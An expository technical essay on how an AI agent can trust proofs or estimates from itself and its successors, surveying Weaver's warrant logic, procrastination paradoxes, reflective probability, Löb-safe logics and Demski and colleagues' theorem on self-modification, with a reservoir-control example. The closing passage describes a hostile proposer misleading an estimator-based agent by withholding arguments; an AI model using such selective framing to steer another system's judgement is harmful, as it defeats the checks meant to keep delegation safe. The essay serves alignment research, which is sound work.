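The agent may prove "A, or T proves A" without proving either half. Suppose the ship won't blow up if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and that if the hypothesis is false, T proves that the ship won't blow up. The ship is safe either way, but nobody knows which half holds, so the rule doesn't apply. Gödel's sentence G is an example that doesn't depend on an open problem. Since G is equivalent to ¬□G, T proves "G or □G", but a sound T proves neither G nor □G.

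The other case concerns statements about all numbers. T may prove "for every n, T proves A(n)" without proving "for every n, A(n)". Goodstein's theorem is an example for PA. Weaver shows that every consistent theory T of the relevant kind has an example, which we get by letting A(n) mean that n doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1 in T.

1. If n doesn't code such a proof, a computation confirms this, so T proves A(n).
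2. If n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n).
3. T can carry out this argument, so it proves "for every n, □A(n)".
4. If T could go on to prove "for every n, A(n)", it would prove its own consistency.

The new rule would let the agent act if T proved □(for every n, A(n)). But this formula means that T proves its own consistency, which is false if T is sound, so a sound T can't prove it.

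The agent can't safely ignore provability by deleting every "PA proves that" from a sentence before deciding what it licenses. For example, PA proves "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves that 0 = 1". After the deletion this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. Adding a truth predicate doesn't work either. If the predicate applies to sentences that contain it, the theory is inconsistent. If it applies only to sentences of the original theory, the agent still can't rely on an unseen proof that uses the predicate.

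### Weaver's notion of a warrant

Weaver's solution uses a concept from philosophy. A sentence is assertible, or warranted, if it has a perfect rational justification. In mathematics this is a proof in the sense of an argument that settles the matter, regardless of whether anyone can write it out in a particular formal system. Weaver writes a box for "is assertible", but □ already stands for provability, so let W(A) mean that A has a warrant. His axioms are:

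- W(A or B) ↔ W(A) or W(B);
- W(A and B) ↔ W(A) and W(B);
- if there is an n such that W(A(n)), then W(there is an n such that A(n));
- W(for every n, A(n)) ↔ for every n, W(A(n));
- W(A → B) → (W(A) → W(B));
- A → W(A), which he calls capture.

The axiom about "for every n" distinguishes warrants from formal proofs. If each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on has a warrant, then "for every n, A(n)" has one too. A formal proof is finite, so it can't combine infinitely many separate proofs.

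Capture rests on the idea that anyone who has a proof can recognise it as one, and so can easily turn a proof of A into a proof that A has a proof. Weaver leaves out the converse, W(A) → A, which he calls release. Assuming release would mean accepting every warrant as sound, including any that relied on release itself, which he considers circular.

Weaver also drops the law of excluded middle, "A or not A", for sentences that mention W. The resulting logic is intuitionistic, so refuting "not A" isn't enough to establish A. His reason is again circularity. If two arguments each rely on the other's validity, there may be no fact about which is valid. A version of the liar paradox shows the problem with the classical law. Let L be a sentence equivalent to ¬W(L), so that L means "this sentence has no warrant".

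1. Suppose L. Then L has no warrant. But capture gives W(L), which is a contradiction. So ¬L.
2. By capture, W(¬L).
3. ¬L means that "L has no warrant" is false. In classical logic it follows that L has a warrant.
4. L and ¬L then both have warrants, so 0 = 1 has one too.

Intuitionistic logic blocks step 3. Release would be worse because it gives W(L) → L. Together with ¬L, this implies ¬W(L), which is L, so the system would contradict itself outright.

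Weaver keeps excluded middle for ordinary arithmetic. Together with capture, this implies that either an arithmetical sentence or its negation always has a warrant, even if no known theory can settle which. So W covers much more than the arguments mathematicians could give, and for arithmetic it behaves rather like truth.

### What the system proves about itself

Let T be any theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA. Weaver extends T to a system T_W by adding the symbol W, the six axioms and a "jump axiom", the statement that every other axiom of T_W has a warrant. From here on, □ refers to proofs in T_W. T_W can then prove that all its theorems have warrants.

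1. Every axiom other than the jump axiom has a warrant, by the jump axiom. The jump axiom has one by capture.
2. Proofs in T_W use a single rule, which infers B from A and A → B. If A and A → B have warrants, so does B, by the fifth axiom. (The rule also allows variables, which the axiom about "for every n" handles.)
3. So every line of a proof has a warrant, including the last.

T_W can carry out this induction over the lines of a proof, so it proves the single sentence "whatever T_W proves has a warrant". T_W also proves of each particular number that it doesn't code a contradiction, so each of these statements has a warrant, and so does the general statement that no number codes a contradiction. T_W therefore proves that its own consistency is warranted. It can't infer from this that it is consistent, so Gödel's theorem still holds.

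Weaver's earlier systems included a weak form of release, a rule that lets one infer A once W(A) has been proved. He leaves it out here because a proof that used the rule k times would establish its conclusion only with k + 1 W's in front.

It remains to show that W(A) is good enough to act on. Weaver proves that if T is sound, T_W never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, with or without W's in front. He sorts false sentences into stages. Stage 0 contains every false sentence of arithmetic, and if A is in one stage, W(A) is in the next. No axiom appears at any stage, and the rule of inference never leads to a sentence that does. Soundness is necessary because if T is PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent, T_W proves □(0 = 1) and therefore W(0 = 1).

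### The box rule

Under Weaver's box rule, W(A) licenses an action whenever A does. With this rule, all four trust problems have the same kind of solution.

| Problem | What the agent has proved | What follows in T_W |
|---|---|---|
| A helper reports a proof | □A | W(A) |
| A proof exists but is too long to write out | □A | W(A) |
| A statement about all numbers | For every n, □A(n) | For every n, W(A(n)), so W(for every n, A(n)) |
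| A is true or provable | A or □A | W(A) or W(A), so W(A) |

The rule doesn't let the agent delete "PA proves that" everywhere. The agent can derive W(A) → W(B) from W(A → B), but no axiom lets it derive W(A → B) from W(A) → W(B). So the true sentence about PA's consistency that caused trouble before doesn't lead to anything false.

An agent that uses the box rule for its own decisions also presses the button. If it waited forever, its target theorem for waiting would be false, yet T_W would have proved that theorem with some number of W's in front. Weaver's result rules this out if T is sound and the target theorem is a sentence of arithmetic.

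### A successor that acts for itself

So far the agent has had a particular report to consider, but when it hands over control, it has to approve every judgement its successor might make. Let Γ be the goal that the water stays below the top of the dam, and write Wᵏ(Γ) for Γ with k W's in front. A successor with the box rule acts when it proves that its action leads to Wᵏ(Γ), for any k. Since whatever T_W proves has a warrant, the parent can conclude that Wᵏ⁺¹(Γ) holds for some k. But it doesn't know which k, and the box rule requires a specific k.

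Letting agents act on a proof of "there is a k such that Wᵏ(Γ)" doesn't help. If the successor acted on such a proof, the parent could prove only that the sentence has a warrant. To prove the sentence itself, which it must do before acting, the parent would have to move the outer W inside "there is", and Weaver's axiom only allows moving W from inside to outside.

Weaver's simplest answer is to forbid the successor to act. It then only proves theorems and reports them to the parent, which doesn't have to recheck the proofs. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The reservoir agent could get a much better proposer this way, but it couldn't install an independent controller at the dam. The restriction also doesn't remove every successor, because the agent's own later self is one. If the value of opening the gate now depends on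 what the agent does in an hour, it still has to reason about a later agent that acts on proofs.

The other answer starts from a countdown in Weaver's interview with Muehlhauser, where he supposes that he is willing to act on W⁹(Γ). He can then build a successor that requires W⁸(Γ), because whatever his successor proves has a warrant, so a proof of W⁸(Γ) gives him W⁹(Γ). That successor can build one that requires W⁷(Γ), and so on. The chain is finite, like the descending series of theories, but all the agents use the same axioms and differ only in what they require before acting.

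To make the chain endless, Weaver replaces the numbers with symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, and adds the axiom κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1 for each i. Agent i may act if it can prove that its action leads to Γ with κᵢ W's in front. For example, agent 1 may activate agent 2 if it can prove that doing so leads to Γ with κ₁ W's in front.

1. If agent 1 activates agent 2, agent 2 will take some action. (Weaver assumes that agent 1 can prove this, perhaps because a brute-force method is known and agent 2 only has to look for a better one.)
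2. Agent 2 takes an action only if it has a proof that the action leads to Γ with κ₂ W's in front.
3. Whatever the system proves has a warrant, so "this action leads to Γ with κ₂ W's in front" has one.
4. By capture, "agent 2 takes this action" also has a warrant.
5. By the fifth axiom, Γ with κ₂ W's in front has a warrant. That is Γ with κ₂ + 1 W's in front, or κ₁, which is what agent 1 needs.

Agent 2 can approve agent 3 in the same way. Because none of the κ's has a definite value, the requirements on successive agents are effectively equivalent, even though they seem stricter for later agents. Shifting every index by one turns each agent into its neighbour without changing what it can prove.

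The new axioms are consistent, because a proof uses only finitely many of them and we can always give finitely many κ's ordinary values, such as 2, 1 and 0. But no ordinary whole numbers satisfy all the axioms at once, since a sequence of whole numbers can't decrease forever. Weaver also assumes without proof that his two main results carry over to the enlarged system.

Suppose each agent can either press the button or activate the next agent, and Γ means that someone eventually presses it. Pressing is always licensed, so each agent can prove that the next one will act, and will do so on the basis of a proof. The five steps then license activating the next agent. If every proposer prefers activating the next agent to pressing the button, nobody ever presses it, even though every activation is licensed. Weaver's result about false sentences does not rule this out, because it covers only an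 ordinary number of W's.

Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. He notes that these licenses don't obey the box rule, so an agent that uses them loses his uniform solution to the four trust problems. Allowing infinite degrees of assertibility might make both the licenses and the uniform solution possible, but he doesn't pursue this. He also doubts that the problem of delegation, as currently posed, has any standard solution. He thought the theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong about endless series of theories made this doubt precise. He told Muehlhauser that "something essential is missing from our current problem description" and that, of the existing approaches, he preferred parametric polymorphism to his own.

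### Can a belief outside the logic do the work?

The simple rule and the box rule both express trust in T through the agent's program instead of through T's axioms. The LessWrong post on escaping the obstacle defends a broader version of this idea, which appeals to a belief outside the logic. It argues that no agent can justify its reasoning from first principles, and compares this with Hume's problem of induction, that logic alone doesn't justify our expectations about the future. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling will reach false conclusions about some games, for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. On this view, an agent can revise the belief that its proofs are true of the world if experience goes against it.

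Such a belief seems to be enough for a helper's reports, although Weaver's examples show that the designers must choose the rule carefully. A commenter on the post kept asking what the agent would do differently when it builds a successor. If the belief doesn't affect the agent's decisions, the agent still needs a proof in T that it doesn't have. If the agent may use the belief when it hands over control, it is in effect reasoning in T plus the reflection schema for T. As before, it can then approve successors that use T, but not successors that share its outside belief and act on it.

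The author suggested that both agents could reason in the larger theory but accept only proofs in T. The commenter answered that the parent is then also limited to proofs in T and can't justify the handover. The author's main reply was that a definition of trust is faulty if it prevents an agent from trusting itself. He accepted the mathematics and treated whether a successor will act acceptably on its reasoning as a separate problem. The commenter thought that a solution to the obstacle must let an agent decide to delegate, though he later conceded that he had held too rigidly to a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable.

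Changing the definition doesn't tell the agent when it may build a successor. If its program uses some rule other than demanding a proof in T, we have to know the rule to tell whether it would also approve a controller that floods the valley. Another participant suggested wrapping the successor in a verifier. If the parent runs the verifier, this is rechecking, and if the successor runs its own, the parent again has to approve a successor that acts on proofs in T.

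### Löb-safe logics

Weaver keeps the step from A to W(A) and gives up the step from W(A) to A. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, makes nearly the opposite choice for logics of knowledge and belief, where K(φ) means that an agent knows φ and B(φ) that it believes φ. The standard logics of knowledge contain the truth axiom K(φ) → φ. Positive introspection, K(φ) → K(K(φ)), also holds in them, so an agent that knows something knows that it knows it. This principle serves as internal necessitation in the proof of Löb's theorem. If the language also contains self-referential sentences, the theorem can be proved for K, and the truth axiom then implies that the agent knows every sentence. Ahrenbach shows that the usual logics of belief fail in a similar way.

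His remedy is to give up positive introspection, so an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it. He also requires that an agent believe φ only if it doesn't believe that it fails to know φ. A weaker version requires only that it not know that it fails to know φ. The aim is for agents to be cautious about their own beliefs without contradicting themselves. An agent in this system can believe "if I believe p, then p" without believing p, which Löb's theorem would rule out.

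But his logics keep the truth axiom and the rule that an agent knows every theorem. Together, these already produce a contradiction when combined with the self-referential sentences that he says a realistic agent must be able to express. Let D be a sentence equivalent to ¬K(D), "I don't know this sentence".

1. If the agent knows D, then D is true, so the agent doesn't know D. Therefore the agent doesn't know D.
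2. That is what D says, so D is a theorem.
3. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows D, which contradicts step 1.

The argument doesn't use positive introspection, so dropping that principle can't prevent the contradiction. Ahrenbach's proofs that his logics are safe show that Löb's theorem doesn't follow from their axioms, but the models he uses contain no sentence like D. This argument doesn't apply to his rules for belief because they don't include B(φ) → φ.

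The reservoir agent could not adopt this remedy for its proofs either. Designers can leave positive introspection out of an operator that represents knowledge, but a theory with enough arithmetic to reason about its checker always proves □φ → □□φ. A logic of belief could at most supplement T, and Ahrenbach's conditions only prevent the agent from ruling out that its beliefs amount to knowledge. To approve a successor, the agent needs the much stronger claim that whatever the successor proves is true.

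## Does the problem remain when the agent weighs probabilities instead of requiring proofs?

An agent that needs a proof, or one of Weaver's warrants, either has it or doesn't. People who run reservoirs usually act on less than that, opening the gate a quarter because they think this is very likely to be best. An agent could likewise take whichever action has the highest expected utility by its own probabilities, including when the action is to build a successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong didn't prove that any agent reasoning this way would trust its successors.

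### Why Löb's theorem fails for degrees of belief

Let P(φ) be the probability that the agent gives to the sentence φ. Suppose that its language also has a symbol for P, so that it can form sentences such as P(⌜φ⌝) > 0.9, where ⌜φ⌝ is the code of φ. If we put "P(⌜φ⌝) > 0.9" in place of □φ, Löb's theorem becomes the claim that an agent can be certain of

if P(⌜φ⌝) > 0.9, then φ

only if it is certain of φ.

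This claim is false. Let φ be 0 = 1. A sensible agent gives 0 = 1 a probability of 0, and if it knows even roughly what its own probabilities are, it is certain that P(⌜0 = 1⌝) is below 0.9. It is therefore certain of the implication "if P(⌜0 = 1⌝) ≥ 0.9, then 0 = 1", because the "if" part is false, but it still gives 0 = 1 a probability of 0.

The implication "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to the consistency of T, and to prove it T would have to rule out infinitely many possible proofs. For the corresponding implication about probabilities, the agent only has to know the probability it assigns to 0 = 1.

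When provability is replaced by a probability of at least 0.9, the proof of Löb's theorem fails at internal necessitation, the line □L → □□L. The probabilistic version of this line would be that if P(L) is at least 0.9, the agent is certain that P(⌜L⌝) is at least 0.9. But a coherent agent can only be certain that P(⌜L⌝) is at least 0.9 − b, for any b > 0. Since L refers to the exact threshold 0.9, this weaker bound is not enough for the rest of the proof.

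### A reflection principle with some slack

To see why b can't be zero, let G be a sentence equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 0.3. Suppose an agent knows exactly what probability it gives G. If that probability is 0.29, the agent knows that G is true and should give it 1. If the probability is 0.3, the agent knows that G is false and should give it 0.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way round this in 2013. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a language can't define truth for its own sentences. They require P to be coherent, which means that P(φ) is the total weight of the models of T in which φ is true, for some way of distributing a weight of 1 over those models. They also require that, for every φ and all fractions a and b,

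if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

The agent is thus certain of its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but may be unsure of their exact values. Christiano and his coauthors proved that a P with both properties exists.

Such a P must assign G a probability of exactly 0.3. If P(G) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain that G is false. If it were below 0.3, the agent would be certain that G is true. At 0.3, the agent is certain that P(⌜G⌝) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but assigns only a probability of 0.3 to its being below 0.3.

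A parent that weighs probabilities can have nearly the trust it needs in a successor that uses the same probability function P. Suppose the parent estimates the probability of φ given that the successor's probability for φ is above 0.9. If P(φ) is 0.95, the parent is certain that the condition holds, so its estimate is 0.95. If P(φ) is 0.5, the parent is certain that the condition fails. Trust can go wrong only when P(φ) is exactly 0.9, as it is for a sentence like G.

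However, the parent can have this trust only one sentence at a time. Let H be a sentence equivalent to P(⌜H⌝) < 1, and suppose the agent were certain that its probabilities are coherent and always obey the reflection principle.

1. The agent could reason that if P(⌜H⌝) were below 1, then by the principle it would be certain of this, and therefore certain of H, which would make P(⌜H⌝) equal to 1. So it is certain that P(⌜H⌝) = 1.
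2. That makes H false, so P(H) = 0.
3. P really does obey the principle, so the agent is certain that P(⌜H⌝) is below 1. That is H, so P(H) = 1, which contradicts step 2.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves the stronger result that an agent with such a P can't give the general statement a probability above 0. Similarly, T can prove for each number that it doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1, but T can't prove that no number does.

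### Endless delay with probabilities

Christiano's logic also runs into the procrastination paradox. Let Sₙ mean "agent n or a later agent presses the button". Suppose all the agents use the same reflective P, and agent n presses if P(Sₙ₊₁) is below 0.99 and otherwise waits.

1. Suppose that P(Sₙ) is below 0.99 for some n.
2. Sₙ₊₁ implies Sₙ, so P(Sₙ₊₁) is below 0.99 as well.
3. By the reflection principle, P gives probability 1 to "P(⌜Sₙ₊₁⌝) is below 0.99", and so to "agent n presses", and so to Sₙ.
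4. This contradicts step 1.

So P(Sₙ) is at least 0.99 for every n, and every agent waits. The button is never pressed, although each agent is at least 99 per cent sure that somebody will press it. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the same four steps work even if an agent waits only when P(Sₙ₊₁) is exactly 1.

Fallenstein wrote a short technical report on the subject, *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*, which MIRI announced in 2014. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* derives a similar result for agents that consult an oracle about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. The oracle can consistently report that somebody will certainly press the button when nobody does. So the probabilistic logic meets the demand for self-trust fairly well but doesn't prevent procrastination. An agent also couldn't run it, since the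 proof that P exists gives no way to compute P.

### The agent in *Understanding Trust*

Demski and colleagues list what an agent would have to believe about itself to not want to rewrite itself, rather than building a logic.

The agent follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. It judges each action by the probabilities it had before it observed anything. A standard example shows why this matters for trust. Someone who can predict the agent perfectly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $100, but only if it would have paid him the $10 after heads. Before the flip, the expected value of being an agent that pays is ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45. An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse to pay, so before the flip it would want to rewrite itself. An updateless agent would pay after heads, so it has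 no need to rewrite itself.

The agent's actual policy is π\*, and E(u | π\*(o) = a) is the utility it expects if it responds to observation o with action a. For each o, the agent chooses the action that maximizes this expected utility. Some actions rewrite the agent's program. Each of these has a corresponding ordinary action that looks the same from outside but leaves the program unchanged, as when a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits.

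For the reservoir agent, suppose there are two observations, a high gauge reading today and a storm warning tomorrow. The agent expects these utilities from its possible pairs of responses:

| | After the warning: release water | After the warning: hold it |
|---|---|---|
| After the high reading: open a quarter | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| After the high reading: keep shut | 0.5 | 0.4 |

After the high reading, it could also open the gate a quarter and hard-wire "release" as its response to the warning. Would it prefer that to just opening the gate and deciding tomorrow?

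### Five assumptions and a proof

Demski and colleagues prove that the agent never strictly prefers a rewrite to its best ordinary action if five things hold.

- *Limited self-modification.* A rewrite fixes the response to one other observation, and that response isn't itself a rewrite.
- *Fine-grained fairness.* A rewrite is worth exactly as much as its ordinary twin would be if the agent's policy already contained the response that the rewrite installs. Opening the gate and hard-wiring "release" is therefore worth 0.8. This excludes worlds that reward or punish the agent for how it thinks.
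- *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that the response which looks best on its own is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The agent is certain that whatever it does will be the action its rule selects. It needn't know which action that is.
- *Faith in joint argmax.* ("Argmax" is the option that makes a quantity largest.) Suppose the agent assumes only that tomorrow it will choose "whichever response belongs to the best pair", without naming the response. Its expected utility, with the best action today, must be at least as high as for the best pair with both actions named.

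Let r be a rewrite available after o that fixes the response to a later observation ō.

1. By fairness, r is worth as much as its ordinary twin together with the response it installs.
2. That pair is worth at most as much as the best pair, here 0.8.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best action today together with "whichever response belongs to the best pair".
4. By action coordination, we can replace that description with "whichever response looks best on its own".
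5. By knowledge of the decision procedure, the agent is already certain that this is how it will choose, so the description adds nothing. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action today.

So r is worth no more than the best ordinary action. In the example, opening the gate is worth at least 0.8, and hard-wiring "release" gains nothing.

Assuming action coordination excludes cases where this decision rule really does fail. Suppose someone asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the first choice in between, and tells it which round it is in. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and anything else earns nothing. If the agent thinks its other choice is red with probability 0.7, red is worth $3.50 and green $3, so it presses red. It would prefer to rewrite itself into an agent that always presses green. A variant of the theory that chooses its whole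 policy at once avoids this failure, and Demski and colleagues prove that, given fairness, it also never prefers a rewrite. But that agent does all its thinking in advance, so the result doesn't satisfy the Vingean principle.

### Has soundness come back under another name?

The assumptions correspond to the premises of the proof-based license. Fairness, like the value equation, determines what a rewrite is worth. Knowledge of the decision procedure corresponds to the code lemma, since it describes how the successor chooses without specifying its choice. Faith in joint argmax corresponds to the reflection premise, since it lets the agent conclude from that description how good the choice will be. Without this last assumption, the argument stops at step 2.

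Suppose the agent hasn't worked out what tomorrow's calculation will select, and gives "release" a probability of only 0.9. Opening the gate is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78, so the agent prefers to hard-wire "release".

Faith in joint argmax has a clear advantage over soundness, because Löb's theorem doesn't forbid it. But it requires more than the reflection premise, which only guaranteed that the successor would do at least as well as its fallback. With faith in joint argmax, the agent must know the full value of its best future choice, or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

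They also point out that the proof puts one expectation inside another, so the agent must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Christiano's framework could make sense of that, but it is still not computable. The trust would also mean rather little, because an agent that knew its own expected utilities to any desired precision would know which action had the highest, unless two were tied, and would then be predicting its successor's choice.

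The theorem also applies only to very modest rewrites. It explains why an agent might leave its program alone, but it doesn't cover a better proposer, which would change the responses to countless observations, or a separate controller at the downstream dam.

### Allowing for error

The theorem still holds approximately when an agent falls a little short of perfect faith. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to the theorem, allows faith to fall short by ε and concludes that no rewrite is better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. In the example, ε is 0.02. The proof uses faith only once, and the steps after it are equalities, so they don't magnify the error. If the agent is also slightly unsure about coordination and about its own procedure, the three errors add up.

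The note then lets the agent learn, using a model by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) in which the agent tests whether competing recommendations yield the rewards predicted for them. If the agent repeatedly faces the same decisions and its estimates track the rewards, the average gain it expects from a rewrite shrinks to zero.

The learning result needs one of three further conditions. The first is that the two responses are statistically independent and one of today's ordinary actions is best whatever the agent does after the warning. The second is weaker, and the agent can check it for itself, but it ensures only trust and perhaps not the best policy. The third is that the agent tries every pair of actions infinitely often, though ever more rarely. The reservoir agent could hardly do this, because some of its actions flood the valley.

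An average that shrinks to zero is also a weak safeguard against rewrites, because the agent needs to prefer a rewrite in only one round to install it. The average would still go to zero even if the agent preferred a rewrite by 0.02 in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The note also still assumes that a rewrite fixes a single response and that the successor keeps the same source of probabilities, so it leaves open what happens when the successor has its own.

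### Why logical inductors haven't settled it

A logical inductor, introduced by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) in *Logical Induction*, is the obvious candidate for a computable source of such probabilities. This algorithm assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about its own probabilities, and refines them as it computes. Roughly, no bettor with limited computing time can make unlimited money from the algorithm's mistakes while risking only a fixed sum.

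Demski and colleagues explain why they couldn't just use a logical inductor in their theorem. An updateless agent acts on its earliest probabilities, and an inductor's earliest probabilities are close to arbitrary. The inductor might start by giving "the dam holds at full load" a probability of 0.5, and an agent that refused to update would keep acting on 0.5 even after a calculation had settled the matter. The agent needs to benefit from its own thinking while remaining updateless in cases like the coin flip, and nobody has yet said exactly how.

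It is also unclear what the agent observes when it only thinks. Demski and colleagues propose treating the full list of its current probabilities as the observation. But a sentence that states the whole list is longer than any sentence on it, so the inductor has not yet assigned it a probability. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat added rules that extend the probabilities to such long sentences. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier worked out an updateless agent based on logical induction, but Demski and his colleagues judge it "not a very good one", and that work produced no theorem about trust.

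Difficulties remain even without updatelessness. Under restrictive assumptions, one can prove that an inductor comes to expect its own choices to do at least as well as a rival program's. The proof requires that the inductor can write out the rival's actions in advance, which excludes any rival that reacts to its surroundings in a way that takes a lot of computation to predict. It also covers only a fixed number of steps. The error at each step shrinks as the inductor learns, but a longer chain has more errors, and 1,000 steps that could each lose 0.001 could together lose 1, the entire range of utility. Experience can't solve this, because the agent doesn't see how the rewrites it rejected would have turned out. Demski and colleagues add that it can't learn from a permanent rewrite either, because it never reaches a time when it has seen all the consequences.

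### Heuristic estimators

In 2022, Christiano and others suggested that a different kind of reasoner, a heuristic estimator, may be able to trust itself. It takes a question with a numerical answer and a list of arguments, which don't have to be proofs, and returns a best guess. It treats two things as independent unless an argument connects them. Suppose the successor opens the gate in half of all possible observations, and the spillway is blocked in a tenth of all possible observations. The estimator guesses that both happen in a twentieth. If it is then given an argument that a blocked spillway makes the successor open the gate, its estimate rises to a tenth.

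An agent that weighs probabilities would need a weaker kind of self-trust than soundness. It would have to expect its later estimates to be right on average, and a wrong estimate wouldn't undermine the whole system as a false theorem does. But its proposers hoped for such an algorithm and had not yet found one, so an agent can't use it to approve successors now.

### What the small checker can no longer do

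The original agent was attractive because a short program could check its proofs no matter who wrote them, and all of these approaches give that up. A small checker could still confirm by computation that the agent's program assigns 0.99 to "this successor will do well". But whether 0.99 is a good estimate depends on everything that went into it, so people would have to understand and trust the whole system that produces the probabilities. The guarantees for logical inductors don't remove this need, since they mostly describe what happens in the long run and allow the probability on any given day to be badly wrong.

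A hostile proposer can also mislead an agent that relies on estimates by choosing which arguments to supply. For example, the proposer could tell the agent how often the successor opens the gate and how often the spillway is blocked, but leave out the connection between them. A valid proof that 0.7 ≥ 0.5 holds whatever the proposer leaves out, provided the axioms are true.
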